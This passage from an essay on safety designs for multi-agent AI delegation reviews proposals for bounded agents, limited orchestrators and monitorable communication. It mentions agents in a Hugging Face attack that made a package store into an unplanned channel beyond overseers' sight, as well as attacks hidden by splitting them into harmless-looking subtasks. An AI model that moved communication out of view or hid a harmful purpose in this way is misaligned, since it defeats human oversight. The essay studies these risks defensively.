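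The second option has the same weakness as CaMeL's approval requests, since people who get too many may stop reading them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting someone in the chain just to take the blame, with no real control over the outcome.

A record of past work could help a parent decide which agents to trust, and the proposal assumes an agent would lose this reputation by behaving badly. That makes more sense for firms than for copies. Two fresh instances of one model have the same weights, so a mistake by one is evidence about both, and a new name shouldn't give the second a clean record.

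Narrow tasks can also hide a harmful purpose. Someone can divide an illegal project into parts that each look harmless, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeing only one part may not recognise the whole. Christiano wanted small pieces so that no copy would read a complete attack, but the same division can stop a copy from seeing what it is helping to do.

### Limiting the root as well as the children

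In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building large systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, information and resources. For example, no single agent should be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and also send messages freely. Narrow agents are easier to test, and people can inspect the messages between them more easily than the inside of a large model. Such systems have less general ability for the same amount of computation, but Hyland and colleagues consider the tradeoff well worthwhile.

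The root orchestrator is the obvious weak point, because if it sees everything and can use every tool, the system again depends on a single powerful agent. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of work an orchestrator may assign, having several orchestrators check each other, and referring choices that affect safety to people. However, a single agent did better on long chains of reasoning in the measured runs, and writing good briefs will be harder for a root that sees little of the task.

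Hyland and colleagues concede that groups of limited agents can behave in unexpected ways, that some research and planning is hard to divide, and that the same skill can be both useful and dangerous. In response, they recommend separating knowledge from authority and proposals from approval, and keeping communication in channels that people can monitor. The attack on Hugging Face shows how important that last condition is, because the agents turned a package store into a channel that nobody had planned. The incident is a warning about their proposal but doesn't test it, because those agents were not limited in the way Hyland and colleagues recommend.

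Some parts of these proposals have already been used or tested. Engineers have used expiring credentials and process supervisors for decades, and one form of token that each holder can restrict further dates from 2014. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested strict control of the text that passes between agents. But *Intelligent AI Delegation* reports no experiments on its reputation markets, liability firebreaks or automatic cancellation, and Hyland and colleagues argue mainly from earlier research and from comparisons with firms, markets and living organisms. A fairly easy first test would be to stop the root of a busy delegation tree without warning and, an hour later, count the sessions still running, the permissions still valid and the jobs still scheduled.
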